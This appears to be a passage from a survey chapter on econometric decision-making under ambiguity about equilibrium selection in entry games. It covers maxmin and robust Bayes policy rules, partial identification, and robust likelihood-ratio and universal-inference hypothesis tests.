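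The policymaker learns nothing about selection from any amount of data, because she has no theory of it to revise. Suppose both firms have entered in 60% of many thousands of markets. If that rate continues, policy A will yield 6 on average and B only 3.6. She still values A at 0 and chooses B, because the firms in the next market could stay out.

This stubbornness comes from her choice of parameters as much as from the updating rule. The general model allows a prior over intervals [l, h] for q, including intervals that contain a single value. Suppose she gives some initial weight to the hypothesis that q is exactly 0.6, independently in every market, and the rest to the interval from 0 to 1 with a uniform average. If the hypothesis is true, she will eventually become certain of it and value A at 6, by a result in Epstein and Seo's paper on symmetry of evidence. She has to decide in advance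 whether such a stable pattern is possible.

### One prior for parameters, none for selection

The policymaker has a single prior μ because of Weak Orthogonal Independence. If she were ambiguity-averse about a parameter that all markets share, bets on different markets could hedge each other, which the axiom forbids. Treating parameters and selection differently is practical because she only has to update one probability distribution rather than a set of them. It also has some intuitive appeal, because η is the same in every market and she can learn about it from data.

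However, even unlimited data may not correct the prior over η, so the usual reason for not worrying about a prior may not apply. In the example with the uniform average, a policymaker who started with probability ½ for η = 0.4 ended at 2/3. One who started at 0.1 would end at about 0.18 after seeing the same unlimited data, so the two would disagree permanently. It is hard to see why a policymaker who distrusts any single prior over selection should rely on a prior over η that evidence cannot override.

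An obvious remedy is to use a set of priors over η as well and take the lowest value of U. Epstein and Seo mention a version of this in the 2010 paper, but they have no axioms for it, and it violates the independence condition that keeps the present model simple. They do not claim that everyone should accept the present model's axioms, but they hope a policymaker will find them simple enough to judge whether they suit her.

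They do not suit her, for example, when she is certain that equilibria are selected in the same way in all markets but does not know how. Firms everywhere might follow the same national news or business customs. At η = 1, both firms would then enter in every market or in none. A bet on entry in market 1 and a bet against entry in market 2 would each guarantee only 0. Half of each would pay ½ for certain, but Weak Orthogonal Independence requires the combination to be worth 0.

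The model allows perfect correlation as one possibility among many. It also allows her to be certain of perfect correlation if she assigns ordinary probabilities to the two cases. It doesn't allow her to be certain that the markets move together but ambiguity-averse about which way they move. To represent those beliefs and preferences, she could use another model in the 2010 paper, which has a set of priors over q but assumes that the same q applies in every market.

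The choice between these models can change which policy is best. Suppose she gives A to 2/7 of the markets and B to the rest. If selection is the same in all markets, this plan yields an average of 30/7 per market whether the firms enter everywhere or nowhere, which is more than the 2 guaranteed by choosing B everywhere. If selection can differ across markets without limit, the plan guarantees only 10/7, so she should choose B everywhere.

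## Bayesian and robust Bayes rules for equilibrium selection

Epstein and Seo's policymaker has a prior over η but none over selection. A Bayesian policymaker also puts a prior on selection and maximizes expected utility. Suppose η = 1 and the Bayesian considers every q from 0 to 1 equally likely. Expected payoffs are linear in q, so only the mean of q, ½, matters. Policy A is worth 5 and policy B 4, as at the midpoint in Gajdos and colleagues' rule. She therefore chooses A, whereas under the maxmin rule she would choose B.

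*Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the same disagreement. The outcome is e^θ under one policy and 29.08 − 3θ under the other, and the data restrict θ only to the range from 1.76 to 4.23. The worst outcomes are about 5.8 and 16.4, so maxmin picks the second policy. Under a uniform prior the averages are about 25.5 and 20.1, which favours the first. The first policy's very good outcomes at high values of θ raise its Bayesian average but don't affect the maxmin choice.

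### Where the prior could come from

A uniform prior depends on how the policymaker describes the problem. Suppose she considers two independent markets with the same q and puts a uniform prior on the chance that both stay empty, (1 − q)². The mean of q is then 1/3, so A is worth 3.3 and B is worth 4.7. She now chooses B, although this prior is no less neutral than her earlier one.

She could instead look for a theory of selection. The best known is in Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One of its two criteria is payoff dominance, by which one equilibrium dominates another if it gives every player more. In the entry game, "both enter" payoff-dominates "neither enters" whenever both costs are below √η, so this criterion implies q = η.

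Risk dominance compares how much the players would lose by wrongly leaving each equilibrium. If firm i expects the other to enter, staying out costs it √η − cᵢ. If it expects the other to stay out, entering costs it cᵢ. "Both enter" risk-dominates if

(√η − c₁)(√η − c₂) > c₁c₂

which simplifies to c₁ + c₂ < √η. This condition holds in exactly half of the small square of costs that allow both equilibria, so q = η/2.

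At η = 0.64, the two criteria recommend different policies:

| | q | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff dominance** | 0.64 | 6.4 | 3.44 |
| **Risk dominance** | 0.32 | 3.2 | 4.72 |

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi dropped it in a later theory. A policymaker who is unsure which criterion the firms follow could assign a probability to each. She should choose A if she gives payoff dominance a probability above about 34%.

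A third source is data on how players have selected equilibria in the past. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, studied construction firms deciding whether to bid for highway contracts in California. They computed all the equilibria of each game and let each equilibrium's probability depend on its features. They found that firms were more likely to play an equilibrium if it maximized joint profits, had a higher Nash product (the firms' gains multiplied together), used mixed strategies, and was not worse for everyone than another equilibrium. The finding about mixed strategies is a problem for analyses that leave out mixed-strategy equilibria, as this version of the entry game does.

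They separated selection from profits by using variables that affect one firm's profit but not the others'. At extreme values of these variables, the other firms' choices are almost certain, so equilibrium selection has little effect and a firm's own choice reveals its profit. Once the researcher knows profits, they can learn about selection from the remaining variation in behaviour.

Their logit selection rule is easy to apply to the entry game. Suppose "both enter" gets an extra score of β because it maximizes joint profits. The firms then play it with probability e^β/(1 + e^β). At η = 0.64, A is better if this probability exceeds 0.67, or β exceeds about 0.71. A precise enough estimate of β would therefore determine the better choice, provided selection in the new market worked as it did in the old ones. Wang's objection to assuming a stable selection mechanism applies here too.

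Otherwise she has to rely on judgement. Someone who knows the industry may be able to tell her that firms usually manage to coordinate, but probably can't give her a full distribution for q.

### Why data may never correct the prior

Let t be the fraction of cases allowing entry in which both firms enter, so q = tη. Suppose t and η are the same in every market, and both firms have entered in 30% of an unlimited number of past markets. Any Bayesian who had not ruled out q = 0.3 is now sure of it. If the next market works the same way, A is worth 3 and B 4.8, so everyone chooses B.

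Now suppose that a new trade association will get firms to enter together whenever they can. The probability of joint entry rises from q to η, but the data only show that η is between 0.3 and 1, because firms may have been coordinating well in a market where joint entry is seldom possible, or badly in one where it usually is.

Two policymakers both start with a uniform prior over η. The first also has a uniform prior over t. The second considers every t possible but thinks high values more likely, and has a prior over t with density 5t⁴ and mean 5/6. After learning that q = 0.3, the first gives each η from 0.3 to 1 a weight proportional to 1/η, and the second gives it a weight proportional to 1/η⁵.

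| | First policymaker | Second policymaker |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean of η** | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| **Middle 90% of the distribution of η** | 0.32 to 0.94 | 0.30 to 0.61 |
| **Value of A** | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| **Value of B** | 3.7 | 4.4 |

They choose different policies, and more data of the same kind will never make them agree. Econometricians call this partial identification. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, explain it by splitting the prior into two parts. Here the first part is the prior over q, which the data revise, and the second is the prior over η given q, which the data cannot revise because every η compatible with q makes the data equally probable. The policymaker's posterior for η is the second part averaged over her posterior for q.

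Both policymakers did learn something about η, since they ruled out values below 0.3. Giacomini and colleagues warn that a change from prior to posterior therefore does not show that the data identify a parameter. A better test is whether the posterior changes when the analyst tries a different prior.

The 90% intervals are also misleading. The second policymaker's interval excludes all values above 0.61, although the data are as compatible with η = 0.9 as with η = 0.4. Moon and Schorfheide's *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* shows that this problem is general. In large samples, Bayesian intervals can lie strictly inside the set of values compatible with the data, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges.

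### Robust Bayes and the Γ-minimax rule

In robust Bayes analysis, a policymaker who cannot justify a single prior can use a set of priors, which statisticians call Γ. The Γ-minimax rule applies maxmin to this set by choosing the option whose lowest expected payoff over Γ is highest. It is called minimax because the version stated in losses minimizes the highest expected loss. The formula is the same as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, but here the analyst specifies the set of priors instead of inferring it from choices.

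Chamberlain points out that the Bayes rule and Wald's rule are the two extremes. If Γ contains a single prior, there is nothing to minimise over, so the rule maximises ordinary expected utility. If Γ contains every prior, the worst one for each option puts probability 1 on that option's worst q, so the rule reduces to Wald's.

A contamination set lies between the extremes. The policymaker starts with a base prior that she mostly trusts, and allows for a share ε of her prior to be something else entirely:

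Γ = {(1 − ε)π₀ + εr : r is any prior}

Suppose that η = 1 and the base prior has a mean q of 0.6. Under the base prior, A is worth 6 and B is worth 3.6. The worst contamination for A is that the firms never enter, and for B that they always do. The guarantees are

- Policy A: 6(1 − ε) + 0ε = 6 − 6ε
- Policy B: 3.6(1 − ε) + 2ε = 3.6 − 1.6ε

| Contamination share ε | Guarantee of A | Guarantee of B |
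|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6 | 3.6 |
| **0.3** | 4.2 | 3.12 |
| **0.545** | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| **0.8** | 1.2 | 2.32 |
| **1** | 0 | 2 |

A has the higher guarantee if ε is below 6/11 (about 0.545), and B if it is above, so she only needs to know which side of the threshold she is on. To choose B, she would have to give her own prior less than half the weight. If she can randomise, she chooses A outright only when ε is below 2/7. Above that, she chooses the lottery with probability 2/7 on A, which guarantees 30/7. The formula is the one Gajdos and colleagues derived, with the base prior in place of the midpoint, which is an improvement if she has a reason for her base prior.

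A contamination set also lets her learn. Suppose ε = 0.6 and the base prior puts all its weight on q = 0.6. With no data she chooses B, which guarantees 2.64, compared with 2.4 for A. She then sees one market with the same q in which both firms enter, and updates every prior in Γ. A contamination that put all its weight on q = 0 gives this observation zero probability, so it drops out, and contaminations with low q lose weight. The guarantees become about 4.65 for A and 2.46 for B, so she switches to A.

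With the set of all priors, she would have learned nothing from a single market. Priors that put probability 1 on some tiny but positive q remain in the set after any number of entries, so A's guarantee stays at 0. More generally, updating the set of all priors returns the same set if the data are possible under every parameter value (Lim and Park 2026, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*).

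### One prior for what the data identify

In the trade association example, the data identify q but not η. For such cases, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, use a set of priors. The set combines a single prior for the identified part with every prior for the rest that gives probability 1 to the values compatible with the identified part. Here that means one prior for q and, for each q, every distribution that puts η between q and 1.

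Suppose the policymaker started with a uniform prior over q and has seen 10 markets, 3 of them with joint entry. Her posterior mean for q is 4/12, or 1/3. Her posterior mean for η can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, depending on the rest of her prior. Once the trade association is at work, A guarantees 10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 and B guarantees 6 − 4 × 1 = 2. She chooses A without taking a view on how well firms used to coordinate.

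She can report lower and upper probabilities in the same way. The probability that η is at least ½ is lowest when η is as small as q allows, so the lower probability is the probability that q is at least ½, which is about 11%. The upper probability is 100%. These lower probabilities form a belief function like Epstein and Seo's, except that the randomness comes from uncertainty about q instead of from the firms' costs.

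Giacomini and Kitagawa also define a robust credible region, which has at least a stated probability under every prior in the set. They prove that if the true set of compatible values is convex and some regularity conditions hold, this region covers that set at the stated rate in large samples. This result removes the conflict that Moon and Schorfheide described.

Comparing the two kinds of interval shows how much a single prior contributes. With unlimited data and q = 0.3, the robust region is the whole interval from 0.3 to 1. The first Bayesian's 90% interval is 11% narrower and the second's is 56% narrower, entirely because of their priors. In Giacomini and Kitagawa's application to monetary policy, every 90% robust region they reported contained zero. When they restricted only the signs of the economy's responses, the standard Bayesian results came largely from the prior.

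The single prior for q is easier to defend than Epstein and Seo's single prior for η, because its influence disappears as data accumulate. Allowing every prior for the rest may be too cautious, because the policymaker then has to take seriously the possibility that η is 1 and that firms have been failing to coordinate 70% of the time. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) compromise by considering only priors close to a benchmark.

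Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, turn this division into a decision rule. For each option, the analyst finds the worst case at every value of the identified parameter. She then averages these worst cases over her posterior for that parameter and picks the option with the best average. If she has no prior, she can instead average over a bootstrap distribution, which she gets by repeatedly re-estimating the parameter on resampled data.

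A common shortcut is to estimate the identified parameter and treat the estimate as the truth. This can lead to a different choice than the robust Bayes rule. Suppose that firms in two regions face the same η but coordinate at different rates, so η must be at least as high as the larger of the regions' entry rates, q₁ and q₂. Both rates are estimated at 0.19, so the shortcut gives A a guarantee of 1.9, and the decision maker chooses B, which guarantees 2. But suppose each true rate is equally likely to be 0.09 or 0.29, independently of the other. The larger rate is then 0.29 with probability ¾ and 0.09 otherwise, so its average is 0.24. A's average guarantee is therefore 2.4, and under the robust Bayes rule she chooses A.

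Christensen and colleagues proved that the shortcut can do worse than their rule, even in large samples, when the worst case has kinks, as the maximum of two rates does. In one example, they used 14 randomised trials of job training to decide whether to offer a programme to young men in Germany. Each trial puts upper and lower limits on the programme's effect in Germany, and the limits are looser for trials with less similar populations. The two highest lower limits, from trials in the United States and Brazil, were −0.319 and −0.330, too close for the data to show which was higher. The shortcut rejected the programme, while their rule, applied to regret, accepted it. For young women both methods accepted it. To get limits that did not contradict one another, they had to let effects differ across populations ten times as much as the study they were following had.

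According to Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), Xu (2026) later replaced the average over the identified parameter with a worst case and allowed randomised decisions. Their own paper, *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, minimises the largest regret and studies cases where sampling error and partial identification matter about equally. In the simplest case, the planner estimates a policy's effect with standard error σ, and the effect in the target population may differ by up to k. If k is at most about 1.25σ, the planner should adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive. If k is larger, infinitely many rules are optimal, and all the optimal rules in a large class randomise.

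*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that under robust Bayes rules, as under Wald's, a loss that no policy can affect may change the decision. In the two-policy example at η = 1, suppose that joint entry also brings traffic that lowers the policymaker's payoff by 3 under either policy. A now yields 7 or 0, and B yields −1 or 6. A guarantees 0 and B guarantees only −1, so she switches from B to A. A Bayesian would not switch, because the traffic leaves the difference between the policies unchanged in both outcomes. Minimax regret also avoids the problem.

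### Planning before the data or choosing after

The Γ-minimax rule has two versions when there are data. In the ex ante version, the policymaker commits to a complete plan before seeing the data, choosing the one with the highest minimum expected payoff over Γ. In the conditional version, she updates every prior in Γ after seeing the data, then picks the option with the highest minimum expected payoff over the updated priors. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) notes that the two versions agree when Γ contains a single prior but not in general.

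For example, suppose a survey will tell the policymaker whether a town is large or small. Its chance of being large is 30%. In large towns η = 1, and in small ones η = 0.4. Firms settle on entry in a fraction t of the cases that allow it. She is sure that t is the same in both kinds of town, but it could be anything from 0 to 1. She has four plans:

| Plan | Expected payoff | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
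| **A if large, B if small** | 4.2 + 1.88t | 4.2 |
| **B in both** | 6 − 2.32t | 3.68 |
| **B if large, A if small** | 1.8 + 1.6t | 1.8 |
| **A in both** | 5.8t | 0 |

She picks the first plan. The survey then shows that the town is large. She has learned nothing about t, so A's guarantee is 0 and B's is 2, and she wants to abandon her plan and choose B.

The plan was a hedge because, if t is low, A does badly in a large town but B does well in a small one. Once she knows that the town is large, B's good result in a small town no longer helps her. A Bayesian avoids this problem because her total is a sum of separate terms, one for each survey result. She chooses A in a large town if her mean for t is above 3/7, whether she decides before or after the survey.

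Christensen and colleagues call their rule Γ-minimax, but it is the conditional version. Their derivation moves the worst case inside the average over possible data, which lets Nature choose a prior after seeing the data, whereas in the ex ante version Nature must choose one prior for all possible data. Giacomini and colleagues state that the two versions generally differ, even for Giacomini and Kitagawa's set of priors. Under regularity conditions, the ex ante rule is a Bayes rule against a least favourable prior, so no other rule has lower risk at every parameter value. The conditional rule lacks this guarantee but is much easier to compute. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) uses an algorithm to find approximate solutions for the ex ante version.

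Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, showed that rectangular sets of priors avoid the conflict. A set is rectangular if combining any prior's belief about what the data will be with updated beliefs from any of the priors, one for each possible result, always gives a prior in the set. The policymaker's set is not rectangular, because t must be the same in both kinds of town. To make it rectangular, she has to let Nature choose t separately for large and small towns. The first plan then guarantees only 0.7 × 4.4 = 3.08, while choosing B in both still guarantees 3.68. She therefore plans to choose B in both, and she still wants to when the survey arrives.

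This consistency requires her set to include the belief that firms never settle on entry in large towns and always do in small ones, which she had ruled out. As a result, her guarantee has fallen from 4.2 to 3.68. The additions also depend on the survey, so if she expected different information, she would have to add different beliefs even though her opinion of the firms was the same.

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, argues that this makes the conditional rule unsuitable for many sets of priors. In Lim's example, a policy's effect lies either between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3, with equal probability, and the decision maker believes that it is zero on average. A study will report the correct range with probability p. Before the study, approving the policy whatever the study finds has an expected loss of 0, the same as rejecting it. If she updates every prior, the worst-case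 loss from always approving averages 2p − 1, which rises from 0 for a useless study to 1 for a perfect one. So even before she sees a result, a better study makes the policy look worse. Lim recommends the conditional rule only for sets that leave beliefs unrestricted in a particular way across the ranges that the data can distinguish. Giacomini and Kitagawa's set qualifies, but a set with an added restriction, such as a zero average effect or a common t, may not.

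Lim and Park observe that people often depart from their plans, as when a drug regulator publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug that satisfies it. They propose that the decision maker predict what she will want to do after each possible result, and plan accordingly. She needs a probability for each result, but not a prior over everything that might explain it. In the survey example, she knows that she will choose B in either kind of town. She values this at 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4.4 = 3.68, the same figure as with the rectangular set, but she does not have to adopt beliefs about the firms that she finds absurd. A policymaker who can bind herself to the first plan does better, with a guarantee of 4.2, as long as she is sure that selection works the same way in large and small towns.

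## Hypothesis tests that hold under every selection mechanism

So far, the policymaker has either known the payoffs in her model or put a prior on them. She may want to check them against data before relying on them. For example, she may need to know whether two firms compete, so that one firm's entry lowers the other's profit, or whether their markets are separate. She would usually use a hypothesis test, in which she starts from a claim, called the null hypothesis, and fixes in advance which data will lead her to reject it in favour of an alternative. Most tests compare likelihoods, the probabilities of the data under each hypothesis. But a game with several equilibria gives a different likelihood for each selection mechanism, so each hypothesis has a set of likelihoods.

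Kaido and Zhang's *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) develops tests that work under any selection mechanism. In its main example, firm k earns uₖ if it enters alone, uₖ + θₖ if both firms enter, and nothing if it stays out. Each θₖ is zero or negative, so unlike the shops in Jovanovic's game, neither firm gains from the other's entry. The firms know u₁ and u₂, but the researcher knows only that they are independent and standard normal.

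The null hypothesis is that θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero. Suppose the alternative is that both are −1. In pure-strategy equilibrium, the outcomes then have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Null: no interaction | Alternative: θ₁ = θ₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither enters** | 25% | 25% |
| **Both enter** | 25% | 2.5% |
| **Only firm 1 enters** | 25% | 30.4% to 42.1% |
| **Only firm 2 enters** | 25% | 30.4% to 42.1% |

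The ranges come from the 11.7% of markets in which u₁ and u₂ both lie between 0 and 1, where only one firm enters but it can be either one. The total share of markets with a single entrant is 72.5% whichever firm enters in those markets.

### Worst-case size and guaranteed power

A test φ gives the probability of rejecting the null after each outcome. Let P₀ and P₁ be the sets of distributions that the null and the alternative allow. The researcher requires

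max over P in P₀ of E_P[φ] ≤ α

so that she falsely rejects the null with probability at most α, often 5%, under every selection mechanism. The left-hand side is the test's worst-case size. Among the tests that meet this requirement, she wants the one with the highest guaranteed power,

min over P in P₁ of E_P[φ]

which is the lowest probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true. Both quantities are easy to get from belief functions. The lowest probability of an event A is ν(A), and the highest is 1 − ν(not A).

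Suppose a researcher sees only one market. If she rejects the null only when firm 1 enters alone, and then 20% of the time, the size is 5%, because firm 1 enters alone with probability 25% under the null. Her power is 8.4% if firm 1 always wins the contested markets but 6.1% if firm 2 does. If she instead rejects 10% of the time when exactly one firm enters, the size is still 5%, and the power is 7.2% whichever firm wins. The second test has more guaranteed power because it ignores which firm entered, the part of the data that selection can change.

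### Least favourable pairs

For two single distributions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the most powerful test rejects the null when the likelihood ratio is high, that is, when the data are much more probable under the alternative. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen extended this result to sets of distributions in 1973. They showed that, for sets of a certain kind, there is a pair of distributions, Q₀ in P₀ and Q₁ in P₁, whose likelihood ratio Λ = Q₁/Q₀ satisfies

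Q₀(Λ > t) = max over P in P₀ of P(Λ > t)
Q₁(Λ > t) = min over P in P₁ of P(Λ > t)

for every cutoff t. Among the distributions that the null allows, Q₀ makes a false rejection most likely. Among those that the alternative allows, Q₁ makes a correct rejection least likely. The sets must come from capacities with the property ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B), which every belief function has.

The test that rejects for high values of Λ is then optimal. Let β be the highest power that any test of size α can have for Q₀ against Q₁. A test that meets the worst-case size requirement has size at most α under Q₀, so its power under Q₁, and therefore its guaranteed power, is at most β. The test based on Λ guarantees power β because it rejects most often under Q₀ among the null distributions and least often under Q₁ among the alternatives.

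In the example, Q₀ gives each outcome a probability of 25%. Q₁ splits the single-entrant markets evenly between the firms, at 36.2% each. The likelihood ratio is 1 if neither firm enters, 0.10 if both do and 1.45 if one does, so the best test for a single market is the second one above.

The even split is not always least favourable. If competition hardly affects firm 1 but greatly hurts firm 2, firm 1 is often the only entrant even when firm 2 wins every contested market. Kaido and Zhang found that the best single-market test in this case rejects with probability 4α when firm 1 enters alone and never rejects otherwise.

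### Hypotheses that overlap

Huber and Strassen's result requires that P₀ and P₁ have no distribution in common. If some P belongs to both, a level-α test rejects with probability at most α under P, so its guaranteed power is at most α. The researcher could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α.

The condition holds in Kaido and Zhang's game for any negative θ₁ and θ₂. Selection does not affect how often both firms enter, which is 25% under the null and less under the alternative. The condition fails in Jovanovic's game, where the probability of joint entry can be anything from 0 to η, so η = 0.4 and η = 0.8 both allow it to be 20%. A researcher who sees joint entry in 60% of a large sample can still reject η = 0.4, provided that η bounds the frequency of entry in each market. But η = 0.8 is not guaranteed to produce such data.

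Sometimes the sets separate only when the alternative is far enough from the null. In an example from Kaido and Zhang, people work in whichever of two sectors offers them better prospects, and the model does not specify what they do if the prospects are equal. Suppose that 1/6 of people would do well only in the first sector and another 1/6 would do well in either. The share seen doing well in the first sector can then be anything from 1/6 to 1/3. If the first group grew to 1/4 of the population and the second stayed the same, the range would be 1/4 to 5/12, which overlaps the original range. The first group would have to exceed 1/3 of the population, twice its original share, for any test to have guaranteed power above α.

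### Data from many markets

With several markets, the researcher must also allow selection to vary across markets and be correlated between them. This permits a very large set of joint distributions, but Kaido and Zhang proved that if u₁ and u₂ are independent across markets, the least favourable pair for the whole sample is formed by using the single-market pair in each market and treating the markets as independent. The researcher can therefore multiply the likelihood ratios from the individual markets and take the cutoff from Q₀.

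The worst selection under the null explains why. The product is highest if every contested market ends in the equilibrium with the highest ratio. This is true in each market whatever happens in the others, so correlation cannot make matters worse. (Correlation did matter for Epstein and Seo's forecasts, where the worst outcome in one market could depend on the outcomes elsewhere.)

Kaido and Zhang compared their test with an ordinary likelihood-ratio test that assumes a separate coin toss in every contested market. They simulated a null under which competition hurts firm 2 much more than firm 1, with the reverse as the alternative. Both tests aimed for a 5% rate of false rejections. The actual rates were:

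| Selection in contested markets | Robust, 100 markets | Ordinary, 100 markets | Robust, 1,000 markets | Ordinary, 1,000 markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate coin tosses** | 2.3% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| **One coin toss for all markets** | 3.2% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| **Least favourable** | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 31.0% |

When the ordinary test's assumption is wrong, more data make the test worse, because its results look increasingly certain but rest on a false model. The robust test is conservative when selection is harmless. At 1,000 markets with separate coin tosses, its false rejection rate is only 0.2%, against an allowed 5%, so it loses some power.

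For some hypotheses, the robust test is very simple. Suppose the null is again no interaction and the alternative is that θ₁ = θ₂ = −w for some w > 0. The researcher sets aside the markets that no firm entered and rejects the null if too few of the rest have two firms. The expected share with two firms is 1/3 under the null and 4Φ(−w)²/3 under the alternative, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Kaido and Zhang proved that, given the number of markets with at least one firm, no other test of the same size has more guaranteed power at any value of w.

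With 20 such markets and α = 5%, she rejects the null if at most 2 markets have two firms, and rejects it with probability 76% if exactly 3 do. At w = 1, the expected share of markets with two firms is only 3.4%, and the guaranteed power is about 99%.

Economists studying market entry were already counting entrants around 1990, because in games like this one the number of firms doesn't depend on which equilibrium is selected. Kaido and Zhang show that counting is optimal for some hypotheses but not all. If the researcher cares twice as much about the effect on firm 2 as about the effect on firm 1, and competition hurts firm 2 more, the best large-sample test compares markets with two firms to markets with only firm 1.

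### Computing the pair

In the examples above, the pair has an explicit formula. In general, the researcher has to find it numerically by choosing p₀ and p₁ to minimise

Σ (p₀(s) + p₁(s)) · ln[(p₀(s) + p₁(s)) / p₀(s)]

where the sum runs over the outcomes s. The constraints are that p₀(A) ≥ ν₀(A) and p₁(A) ≥ ν₁(A) for every event A, so that each distribution lies in the core of its belief function. The sum would be smallest if the two distributions were identical, so the programme looks for the two that are hardest to tell apart. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, which means that standard software can solve it reliably.

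The entry game has four outcomes and therefore 16 events, but three events are enough to capture all the model's restrictions: "neither enters", "both enter" and "only firm 1 enters". The model fixes the probabilities of the first two and puts a lower and an upper limit on the third. The probability that only firm 2 enters is one minus the sum of these three. Econometricians call a collection of events "core-determining" if it captures all the restrictions. The researcher can safely drop redundant events, but dropping any others will generally give her the wrong pair.

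### When the null leaves a parameter open

In practice, hypotheses rarely fix every parameter. Suppose the researcher wants to know only whether firm 2's entry affects firm 1. The null is θ₁ = 0, and θ₂ can be zero or any negative number. A parameter like θ₂, which affects the data but isn't being tested, is called a nuisance parameter.

Kaido and Zhang handle it with a criterion that resembles Epstein and Seo's, averaging over parameters and taking the worst case over selection. A false rejection costs 1 and a failure to reject a false null costs ζ (zeta). Let τ be the prior probability of the null, and let μ₀ and μ₁ be priors over the parameter values under each hypothesis. The risk of a test is

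τ × (worst-case size, averaged over μ₀) + (1 − τ) × ζ × (1 − guaranteed power, averaged over μ₁)

An average of belief functions is a belief function, so a least favourable pair still exists if the two averaged sets do not overlap. The best test rejects when τQ₀(s), the expected loss from rejecting, is less than (1 − τ)ζQ₁(s), the expected loss from not rejecting. Equivalently, it rejects when the likelihood ratio Q₁(s)/Q₀(s) exceeds τ/(ζ(1 − τ)).

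This test limits false rejections on average over θ₂, but at some values of θ₂ it may reject a true null too often. To limit them at every value, the researcher needs the least favourable prior μ₀. An algorithm from 2023 finds it approximately by extending Chamberlain's method to models with several equilibria:

1. Write μ₀ as a weighted mixture of a fixed list of simple densities.
2. For given weights and a given τ, average the belief functions, solve the convex programme for the pair, and calculate the risk of the resulting test.
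3. Adjust the weights and τ to make this risk as high as possible. As in Chamberlain's method, the risk is concave, here in τ and the weights multiplied by τ.
4. Repeat the process for different values of ζ until the highest risk equals α.

The last step is to find the root of an equation in one unknown. Numerical error can produce several apparent roots, so plotting the function is a useful check.

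The published illustration tests θ₁ = 0 with mixtures of 9, 16 and 25 gamma densities for −θ₂. With ζ = 0.065, the size is below 5% for all three. The likelihood ratio is high if exactly one firm enters, equal to 1 if neither does, and much lower if both do. Exactly one firm enters at least half the time under the null, so a researcher with a single market cannot reject every time she sees one entrant and has to randomise, as in the simpler tests above. The least favourable prior puts much of its weight near θ₂ = 0, but its shape changes with the number of densities because the algorithm approximates the highest risk rather than the prior that produces it.

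At ζ = 0.065, a false rejection counts about 15 times as much as a missed interaction. A policymaker may have no reason to weigh her mistakes this way. If she knows how much she would lose from each mistake, she can set ζ accordingly and skip the fourth step.

### Comparison with moment-inequality tests

Most applied work on such games uses moment inequalities instead. For each parameter value, the researcher checks whether the observed frequency of every event A is at least ν(A), allowing for sampling error. She usually uses the bootstrap to decide how large a shortfall to tolerate. She also needs a tuning parameter to decide which inequalities are close enough to binding to matter.

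These tests are generally valid only in large samples, and most assume that outcomes follow the same distribution in every market or are at most weakly dependent. These assumptions restrict how equilibria are selected, often implicitly. Kaido and Zhang's test for two fully specified hypotheses needs neither assumption, and its cutoff is exact in samples of any size. It also has an optimality property, while other methods for small samples, such as Li and Henry's, are designed only to be valid.

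A moment-inequality test requires heavy computation because of the bootstrap, which may involve solving an optimisation problem on every resampled data set. The 2023 algorithm has a formula for the cutoff but must solve nested optimisation problems to construct the test. If the data include a continuous variable, such as market size, it has to solve the convex programme again for every observed value, which becomes slow in large samples.

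### Universal inference

Kaido and Zhang (2025), in *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models*, gave up optimality to get a test that copes more easily with nuisance parameters and continuous variables. They adapted a method that Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan had proposed in 2020 for models with a single likelihood. The test works as follows:

1. Split the markets into two halves. Estimate all the parameters from the first half by any method, and choose a distribution q̂ that is compatible with the estimate.
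2. For each parameter value θ that the null allows, find the compatible distribution q_θ that is hardest to distinguish from q̂.
3. In the second half, divide the likelihood under q̂ by the highest likelihood under any q_θ.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two ratios. Reject the null if the average exceeds 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test.

In the entry game, the second step needs no numerical search. Suppose that q̂ makes firm 1 the entrant in 70% of single-entrant markets, and that the null allows θ₁ = θ₂ = −1. At that value, firm 1's share can be anywhere from 42% to 58%, so q_θ uses 58%, the closest permitted share to 70%. If the researcher fixed the share at 50% instead, she might reject the null only because firm 1 was the entrant in most of the contested markets.

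The cutoff of 20 comes from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. To see that the ratio has such a mean, suppose that the null is true and θ is the true value. The denominator is at least the likelihood under q_θ, so the ratio is at most what it would be with q_θ in the denominator. Because q_θ is least favourable, the mean of this larger ratio is highest when the data come from q_θ itself. For one market, that mean is

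Σ q_θ(s) × q̂(s)/q_θ(s) = Σ q̂(s) ≤ 1

and for independent markets the means multiply, so the product is also at most 1. The argument makes no use of sample size. The cutoff also stays the same however many parameters the model has, whereas in a standard likelihood-ratio test it rises with the number of restrictions.

The basic version lets selection differ from market to market but assumes outcomes are independent across markets. To allow arbitrary dependence, the researcher must base the first step on features of the data that selection cannot affect under the null, such as the number of entrants. Otherwise the estimate from the first half could carry information about selection in the second half.

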